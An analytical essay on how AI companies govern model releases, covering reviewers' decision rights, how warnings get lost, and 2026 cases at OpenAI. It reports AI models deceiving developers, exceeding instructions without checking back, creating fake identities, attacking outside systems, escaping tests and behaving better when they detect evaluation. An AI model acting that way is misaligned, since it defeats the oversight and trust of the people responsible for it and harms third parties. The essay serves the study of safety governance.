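The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model, while the delay happens once. Lifland's figures assume the company keeps to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Even then, the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

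These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much safer the models would be. Six weeks of work on alignment and security, with 100 more people helping, could reduce the risk considerably even if progress slowed by only two days. Capability staff are supposed to accept that kind of trade, since safety would get a lot of resources while progress barely slowed. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January. An extension would hurt the company more if a competitor had released a better model by then.

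## Who can stop a release, and where safety staff sit

Amodei could postpone Anthropic's next training run because he runs the company. A safety researcher who wants a delay needs either his agreement or the formal power to stop work without it. Companies' policies give their reviewers one of four powers: to advise, to be consulted, to delay or to veto.

If a group can only advise, the decision-maker may ignore its opinion or never ask for it. If the group has a right to be consulted, the decision-maker must ask for its view before acting but can still reject it. A group with the power to delay can stop a release for a set time or until the company meets a condition. A group with a veto can block a release until it changes its mind or a higher authority overrules it.

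Even a limited power to delay a launch helps a reviewer bargain. Suppose a launch brings in $10 million a week and a reviewer can delay it for four weeks. The product manager stands to lose $40 million, and so has reason to accept any fix that costs less than that. If the reviewer only had a right to be consulted, the product manager could hear the request and launch without the fix.

### What the companies' policies allow

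Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Its recommendations on release go to the chief executive or a designee, who may also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. This makes its right to be consulted weak, although it normally reviews every covered release.

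The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A chief executive who tires of a member's objections can decline to reappoint them. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible for any reviewer but also makes disruption a reason to reject a safeguard.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, sits above the leadership. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's task as overseeing major model releases. The framework lets the committee review decisions and demand information, and lets the board reverse a decision. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California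 allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the committee gained formal authority to halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. OpenAI hasn't announced any release that the committee stopped.

OpenAI's newer legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds little to this. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but refers readers to the older framework for the details of who decides. It does give the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for the European Union.

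Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Because both had to agree, the officer could in effect veto a release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. As a co-founder, he can refuse the chief executive more easily than most employees can, but he also helps lead the research that the officer has to judge.

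Anthropic set up the Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors and eventually a majority. The Trust can't stop a release, but the directors it elects could later replace a chief executive who released models recklessly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) allows general release of a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The framework gives several internal councils as examples of such bodies. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff recommend a release by arguing that they have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates make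 the final decision.

| Company and date of the policy | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Safety and Security Committee; board |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the Trust only through its choice of directors |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal council | Not specified |
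| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified |

In at least three of the four companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for commercial results. Only Anthropic's policy required the agreement of a particular person besides the chief executive.

The formal power to block a release can also fail in practice if whoever holds it doesn't know the release is happening. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that, according to a former OpenAI employee, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

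Adding reviewers helps only if they catch different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each object to 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either can veto a release, they stop 91% of the dangerous models and 19% of the safe ones. If both must object to stop a release, they stop 49% and 1%. But OpenAI's advisory group, chief executive and board committee probably all depend on the same test results. If a test misses a danger, each of them is likely to miss it too, so the second and third reviews add less protection than independent reviews would.

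### How OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

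Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance. The fault was closely tied to this selling point, because users have fewer chances to notice that a model has exceeded its instructions when it works alone for longer.

The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, but not deception or overstepping instructions. However, once a model reaches the High or Critical level in a tracked category, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work against a misaligned model as well as against malicious users. It can argue, for example, that the model shows very few signs of deception. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack, and a stronger successor would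 probably have received the same rating, so bad alignment results would have weakened the case for releasing the successor. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when it listed deception among the behaviours that could block a launch.

Cancelling Astra 6.1 was expensive for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a commentary for the newsletter Transformer, points out that the cancellation came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call it a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety, which makes that explanation less convincing.

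Other circumstances made the lost launch easier to bear. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept its investment in pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so for customers waiting for a better Astra, the veto was closer to a delay of several weeks.

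OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press, but a head of safety could do that whether she had made the decision or only supplied the evidence. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated had the final say unless the board stepped in. Outsiders can't tell how much power Jain's staff had in practice. They may have had something close to a veto, if they could fail the model and nobody was prepared to overrule them. Or Altman may have weighed their results against the lost launch and agreed with them, in which case they were only advising him and he could decide differently next time.

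A company that stops a release may still use the model internally. Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model stays "in the company" or reaches users. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* also listed alignment testing as part of OpenAI's approach to using models internally. Staff who enforce a rule during training could stop a model before anyone has planned its launch, when stopping is usually easier.

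### Why departments need to differ and still work together

Formal powers matter most when safety staff and other staff disagree. In *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967), Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School compared how six plastics companies managed that kind of disagreement, using interviews and questionnaires with dozens of managers in each.

Lawrence and Lorsch measured how far the sales, research and production departments differed in four ways: how formal their structures were, how much their managers cared about relationships rather than tasks, how far ahead they looked, and which goals they pursued. They called this differentiation. A production manager needs to know within hours that a machine has failed, while a research chemist may wait years for a result, so it would be foolish to run their departments the same way. They used "integration"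 to mean how well departments worked together when they had to.

The more two departments differed, the harder they generally found it to cooperate. Yet in the two most successful companies, departments differed strongly and still cooperated well, partly because these companies had separate integrating departments whose staff had habits of thought between those of the groups they connected. Effective integrators had influence because colleagues respected their knowledge, and these integrators believed their rewards depended on a product's overall success. When departments disagreed, managers argued openly until they solved the problem instead of playing down the disagreement or letting the more powerful side force a result.

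How much departments needed to differ depended on the business. In a book published the same year, Lawrence and Lorsch also studied two food companies and two container makers. The container market was stable, and the more successful container maker had fairly similar departments and left coordination to senior managers.

Ten companies are a small sample, and success may have made good cooperation easier instead of resulting from it. But the plastics business, with its rapid technical change, resembles AI development more than the container business does. If the findings carry over, an AI company needs people whom both safety researchers and product managers trust, and whose careers don't depend on one group's metrics. It shouldn't make its safety researchers think like product managers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a start because it brings several groups together, though its members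 presumably return to other jobs after each review.

### Opposed advocates or one investigator

Companies can put safety staff in a separate team with its own chain of command, ideally one that leads to the chief executive or the board. They can also embed safety staff in the research and product teams whose models they assess, or merge the safety and research departments under one head.

The case for separation is that people find it hard to judge work their own manager wants to finish. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a less obvious argument in *Advocates* (1999), a paper on why courts and other organizations often rely on opposed sides instead of one neutral investigator. Their argument works even if the investigator has no preference about the outcome. It assumes that nobody can observe how hard the investigator searched, so the investigator's pay or career is tied to what the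 organization decides.

Suppose a company plans a limited release of a model. It would release the model to everyone if it got evidence of large benefits, and cancel the release if it got evidence of danger. If it gets both kinds of evidence, or neither, it keeps to the plan. Each search for evidence takes the investigator 1 unit of effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. The company rewards the investigator only when the findings change the plan.

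Searching on one side changes the plan 40% of the time. Searching on both sides changes it with a probability of

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%,

because findings on both sides cancel out. The second search adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a reward, so the investigator will bother with it only if the reward is at least 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 units. The company then pays 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units on average for work that costs 2.

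Now suppose it hires two advocates. One looks for benefits and gets a reward if the company releases the model to everyone, and the other looks for danger and gets a reward if the company cancels. Each succeeds with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so a reward of about 4.2 units is enough, and the company pays 2 units on average. If each search had a better than even chance of finding something, no reward for changing the plan could persuade a single investigator to look for both benefits and danger. Someone who had already found large benefits would only lose by looking for danger.

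The head of a merged research and safety department is in the single investigator's position if the company gives credit mainly for decisive results. If the company can reward careful searching directly, the problem disappears. Opposed advocates, however, each have a reason to withhold evidence that helps the other side. A safety team that wants to cancel a release might not mention how well the safeguards performed. Using opposed advocates works only if both sides have enough staff, computing power and access to find what the other leaves out, and safety teams don't always have these.

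The main argument for embedding or merging is that a separate team may learn about a problem too late. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that the people who write its assessments are not the ones closest to the models. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can suggest a different reward signal early on, when the change is easy to make, whereas a separate reviewer who finds the same fault just before launch has to ask for a delay.

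The argument for embedding safety staff in product teams is strongest for faults that engineers would want to fix anyway, such as a model that deletes a user's files. It is weaker when the fix would make the product slower, more expensive or less popular, because an embedded researcher then has to oppose colleagues and perhaps the manager who writes their next performance review. A company could get both early fixes and an independent check by embedding most of its safety staff but leaving the final assessment to a small separate team.

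### OpenAI's reorganizations in the summer of 2026

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded from leading alignment to overseeing research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the post, and Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

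Chen argued that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Another reason, according to a part of the memo seen by WIRED, was that OpenAI was training models much faster and the time between releases had fallen greatly. Shorter gaps between releases make it harder to fit in a separate review at the end of development, which supports Chen's case for involving safety staff from the start. But they also give a joint head more reason to spend less time on safety work.

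Critics of the merger argued that a safety team reporting to a research leader has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. When safety and research have separate heads, a dispute they can't settle goes to someone above both of them. After the merger, Glaese can settle such a dispute herself, and Altman may never learn of it. Her background in alignment makes her a plausible integrator in Lawrence and Lorsch's sense. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it rewards her for the overall result or mainly for research progress.

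OpenAI disputes the second change, the reported break-up of the Preparedness team at the end of July. It told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, the company said it had made only one leadership change. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a team. Neither side disputes that senior staff now divide the work by subject, and TNW's original article says that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves, one of the three categories the framework tracks. According to OpenAI, these staff all report to Jain, who can still bring the assessments together. TNW's interpretation is that no single team now has an overall view, and that the people making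 the assessments sit within the groups building the product.

Soon after these changes, OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which suggests that the changes had not badly weakened the safety staff. These decisions also count against the claim that a safety group needs its own chain of command to stop anything. They are weak evidence for the merger, though, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and executives might have been just as cautious with separate teams. A fairer test would come when a competitor is ahead and there has been no recent incident.

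The frequency of the changes may matter as much as their direction. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. That September it reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to connect them more closely, and in October it closed the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 the company closed Mission Alignment, a team created in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. With the July merger, that makes five changes in 26 months, not counting the disputed one.

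Few of OpenAI's safety staff worked in the teams that closed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, put the total number of safety staff at about 200, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter listed groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations, and said that other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research. Closing a small team can attract more attention than its share of the work deserves, but researchers who lose their manager, budget and contacts have to replace them even if the research continues.

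### What ethics staff and banks have experienced

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to draw attention to ethical problems in companies organized around product launches. They also had trouble quantifying their work, while their colleagues' goals came with metrics. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on to learn about products and persuade product teams to change them.

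Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for each new practice instead of relying on an established procedure. Employees who raised problems could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds. This suggests a practical advantage of decision rights. If a company's rules require a safety review, a reviewer can ask for more time as part of the job, without depending on colleagues' goodwill.

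Interviews with 25 people can show how these problems arise but not how common they are, and employees with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to talk. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness and similar harms, before most companies had frontier safety frameworks. Staff who test models for biological weapons risks today may have better support, since a published policy requires their tests.

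In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based partly on interviews with practitioners, Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that red-teaming should go beyond testing systems that developers have already built. A red team that starts work at that stage, even an independent one, can find faults in the system but has little influence on the company's decision to build it.

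Banks provide better evidence on whether senior risk staff make a difference, because banks differ in how much authority they give these staff and their losses are easy to count. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives and earned a large salary relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee had experienced members and met often.

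Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, meaning smaller losses on their shares' worst days. They also had fewer bad loans and better profits. Stronger risk management was also linked to lower tail risk from 1995 to 2010 as a whole. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board and not to the chief executive.

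A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the reason the bank avoids them. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to address this, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Risk officers also have decades of data on loans that went bad, while the head of safety at an AI company may have to argue for a delay based on a test that has existed for only six months.

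Within those limits, the evidence from banks suggests that safety staff need rank, pay and access to the board, which depend partly on whether their team is separate or merged. By these measures, a co-founder serving as Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position than an advisory group whose members serve one-year terms at the leadership's discretion. An interim head of safety who reports to a vice-president has a weaker position than Heidecke would have had with direct access to the board, though nothing suggests that Heidecke had such access either.

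### Evaluators from outside the company

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but called it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making that decision. A developer earns money from having the best model on the market, and a careful decision by one company doesn't bind its competitors. Jackson proposes regulation in which governments assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

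Outsiders already test models, but they often have no say over the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model, so the report could only inform people who were already using it. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, and it carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

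Several proposals from late 2026 would put outsiders inside AI companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for a law that would embed evaluators in the companies and let the government block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would have government evaluators work inside AI developers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government evaluations before release and independent assessments. This proposal is more limited because the evaluators could work from their own offices.

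The Hugging Face incident shows what an evaluator inside the company might add. OpenAI's models escaped during internal tests, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced, before the company had offered them to anyone. An outside laboratory that received only finished models would have had nothing to test. An evaluator inside the company with access to the monitoring logs could have asked why nobody was watching the models. If the same few engineers were approving every exception to the security rules, the evaluator might have noticed that too.

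Outside evaluators also have less to fear from the company's managers than employees do. OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers in October. But outside evaluators still depend on the company to explain its systems, grant access and answer questions, and after a year in the same building they may start to see problems as its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and has limited each inspector's time at one site, normally to seven years, to protect their objectivity. Evaluators may also hope to work for the company next, because AI companies are competing for the same few experts.

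Whether embedded evaluators could stop a release would depend on the powers the law gave them. If they had access but no authority, they could give well-informed advice, but the company could still launch against it. If they could delay a release until the company answered their objections, they would have more influence than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has under the company's own rules. A government veto would be stronger still, but it would bring back the problem of the two reviewers who wrongly object to safe models, and users would lose the benefits of those models.

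## How warnings travel and where they stop

A reviewer with the authority to stop a release can use it only after learning that something is wrong. In a large company, the person who notices a problem is rarely the one who can act on it, so the news passes through several people, and most of them shorten it. In *Organizations*, March and Simon called one risk of this process uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, so the next person can't see how doubtful it was.

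March and Simon treated this as a normal result of dividing work, since an executive who read every test log would have no time to make decisions. Summarizing also gives influence to whoever writes the summary, because readers can decide how far to trust the writer but usually can't check the evidence. March and Simon expected doubts to disappear earliest when the evidence is complex and the organization has no good words for it, which is often true of new behaviour in an AI model.

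### From a tester's doubt to a closed ticket

Suppose a tester reads 200 conversations with a new model. In three of them, the model seems to detect that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. If it does this often, the test results will make it look safer than it is.

| Who reports | What they pass on | What the next person can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Three of 200 conversations look suspicious, but I may be misreading them and I checked only one kind of task | The conversations themselves |
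| Team lead | The model noticed the test in 1.5% of conversations | That the true rate could be above 4%, and that nobody checked other tasks |
| Evaluation manager | The test results are valid | That anyone found a problem |
| Release coordinator | Ticket closed | That anyone asked |

Nobody in this chain lied. The team lead's report had a space for a percentage, the manager had to state on a form whether the results were valid, and the coordinator had to clear open tickets before the launch. Even careful people lose details this way. If each person who passes on a report has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat has a 51% chance of remaining after three steps and a 33% chance after five.

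The loss is more serious when several groups each have a weak sign of the same problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is getting around its restrictions, and three groups each see a sign that is eight times as likely when the model is doing this as when it is not. Each sign alone raises the chance to about 7%. If the company investigates only above 10%, all three groups will close their tickets. Anyone who saw two of the signs would put the chance at 39%, and anyone who saw all three would put it at 84%.

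This assumes that the signs are independent. If a single harmless software fault caused all three, the second and third add little evidence. But someone still has to see them together to find that out.

### What Diane Vaughan found at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA had launched it.

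Engineers had seen damage to these seals since 1981. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It differs from uncertainty absorption because the same people can keep all the evidence and stop finding it alarming. But Vaughan also found that specialization and shortened briefings kept senior managers from learning much of what the engineers knew, which is close to what March and Simon described.

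The evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the rocket's manufacturer, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, said the cold was "away from goodness" but couldn't quantify the danger, much as OpenAI's testers had only a feeling about GPT-4o. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the company's advice. The NASA managers who had heard the objection didn't mention it to the officials who gave final approval. According to Vaughan, they considered it settled, and the agency's rules didn't require them to report it.

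Managers at one level therefore heard the warning and overruled it, and the people above them never received it. These two failures need different remedies. When a warning gets lost, a company can improve its reporting or make one person responsible for comparing reports. When leaders hear a warning and reject it, better reporting doesn't address the problem, so whether anyone else can stop the work matters more. Leaders may also be right to reject a warning, since many warnings turn out to be wrong.

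The engineers' charts made their case look weaker than it was. The charts included only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When a presidential commission added the undamaged flights, the full data showed that seals had been damaged on all the coldest launches but on only a few of the others.

Vaughan argued that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Critics can reply that this excuses too much. On the last evening, the people who knew the rocket best warned the managers directly, and the managers demanded proof that the launch was dangerous when they would normally have demanded proof that it was safe.

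### The signs OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face and other outside organizations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May. OpenAI hasn't named the team or said whom it told. The team may have kept the observation to itself or passed it on in a form that made it sound minor.

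A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue. This warning did reach people who could respond, but no public account suggests they knew what the other team had seen in May.

On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests after another alert. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until the next day.

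The response on 5 July fits local rationality fairly well. A security team that closes a weakness and gets a system working again has done its job by its usual measures. Judging whether the models' behaviour made further testing unsafe was more a job for alignment researchers. This division of responsibilities is an inference, because OpenAI has said little about who took part.

Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were, since on-call staff also see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's own documents differ slightly on how much to blame them. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, published the same day, was harsher and said they "should have".

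OpenAI promised clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The rule about restarting may matter most, because someone who needed approval to resume testing in July could have asked every team whether it had seen anything similar. But a rule doesn't guarantee a quick response. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026) describes a later case in which an alarm sounded during a training run and nobody stopped it for two and a half hours. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applies only to the most severe alerts.

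### The warnings that executives heard

Months before the incident, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them in September 2026. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's version of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures.

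"Overruled" is more accurate than the headline's "ignored", since the executives read the warning and gave a reason for rejecting it. Uncertainty absorption can't explain their decision unless the emails left out something important.

The warning also concerned a weakness that mattered in the incident. OpenAI later found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. It estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the version available in spring may have been less effective, and outsiders don't know whether the employees' proposals would have covered these tests.

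OpenAI's chief scientist had instead said that the monitoring was missing because the company underestimated the model. Both explanations could be true, since executives who thought a model posed little danger would have had less reason to delay its launch for monitoring.

According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), employees told the Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, Altman probably depended on what those two chose to tell him.

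OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, he also acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve faster and said it acts promptly when outside researchers report security flaws, which some of those researchers dispute.

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised complaints about security with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict controls. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that in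 August 2026 a senior product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

Some of the staff who complained concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They could be wrong about the motive, and a board member who heard their concerns may also have heard reassurances from managers. But if the complaints went to the board, a lack of channels was not OpenAI's main problem. Knowledge from May didn't reach the people who needed it in July, but executives who did receive a related warning decided the schedule mattered more.

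### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to speak up. The possibility that they might leave gives their complaints force, but they lose that leverage once they go.

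Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first. When a public school declines, for example, the parents who would have complained most effectively may move their children to private schools. An AI company can lose its most concerned safety researchers in the same way.

He also noticed that leaving doesn't protect people from harm that an organization does to everyone. A customer who switches to a better car no longer has to drive the bad one, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in a world with its models. This gives the researcher a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst, but it also makes it easy to keep justifying another year of unsuccessful objections.

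Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 followed this pattern of voice and then exit. As a leader of the Superalignment team, he had argued with the company's leadership over priorities and struggled to get computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his public explanation. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, where he could continue similar work.

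Leike's complaints drew more attention when he left than they had while he worked at the company. Eleven days after he published them, OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests the company was responding to the resignations, but it may have planned the committee earlier. The remaining members of Leike's team had lost the leaders who spoke for them.

Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that same month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from most of these agreements. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could tell almost nothing from a quiet departure about whether the person had safety concerns.

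### The dismissals of October 2026

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026 and gave the handling of information as the reason. They disagree about whether that was the real reason.

Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Forlini quotes him as replying, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he heard a similar reason and that he never shared the company's intellectual property. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that OpenAI was still developing rules for such an unusual investigation while it was under way. They also deny leaking information to a journalist.

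Wang's case concerned an executive's email. The letter says the executive had given her access to it for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. It also says that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including keeping outside safety auditors inside the company.

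The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employer can have good reasons not to publish details of misconduct, and the researchers have reason to present their own conduct favorably. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers can't be free to disclose whatever technical secrets they choose. But he thought it was crucial to know what kind of information was involved in order to judge the dismissals, and that OpenAI had said too little about it.

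The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. Employees can avoid breaking a rule if they know exactly which one a colleague broke. But if they know only that the colleague talked to outside researchers, they may stop talking to outsiders altogether or leave a doubt out of an email, so uncertainty absorption begins with the person who saw the problem.

### The safety writer who resigned

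David Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's coverage reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. Robinson had led the safety team's transparency work and the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he was also responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, so few people knew more about what such reports include and leave out.

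Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's culture rather than any missing rule. He argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care or for considering major changes. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

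The method worked reasonably well for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so Robinson's argument is much stronger for failures that a company can't reverse. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports Robinson's call for AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants.

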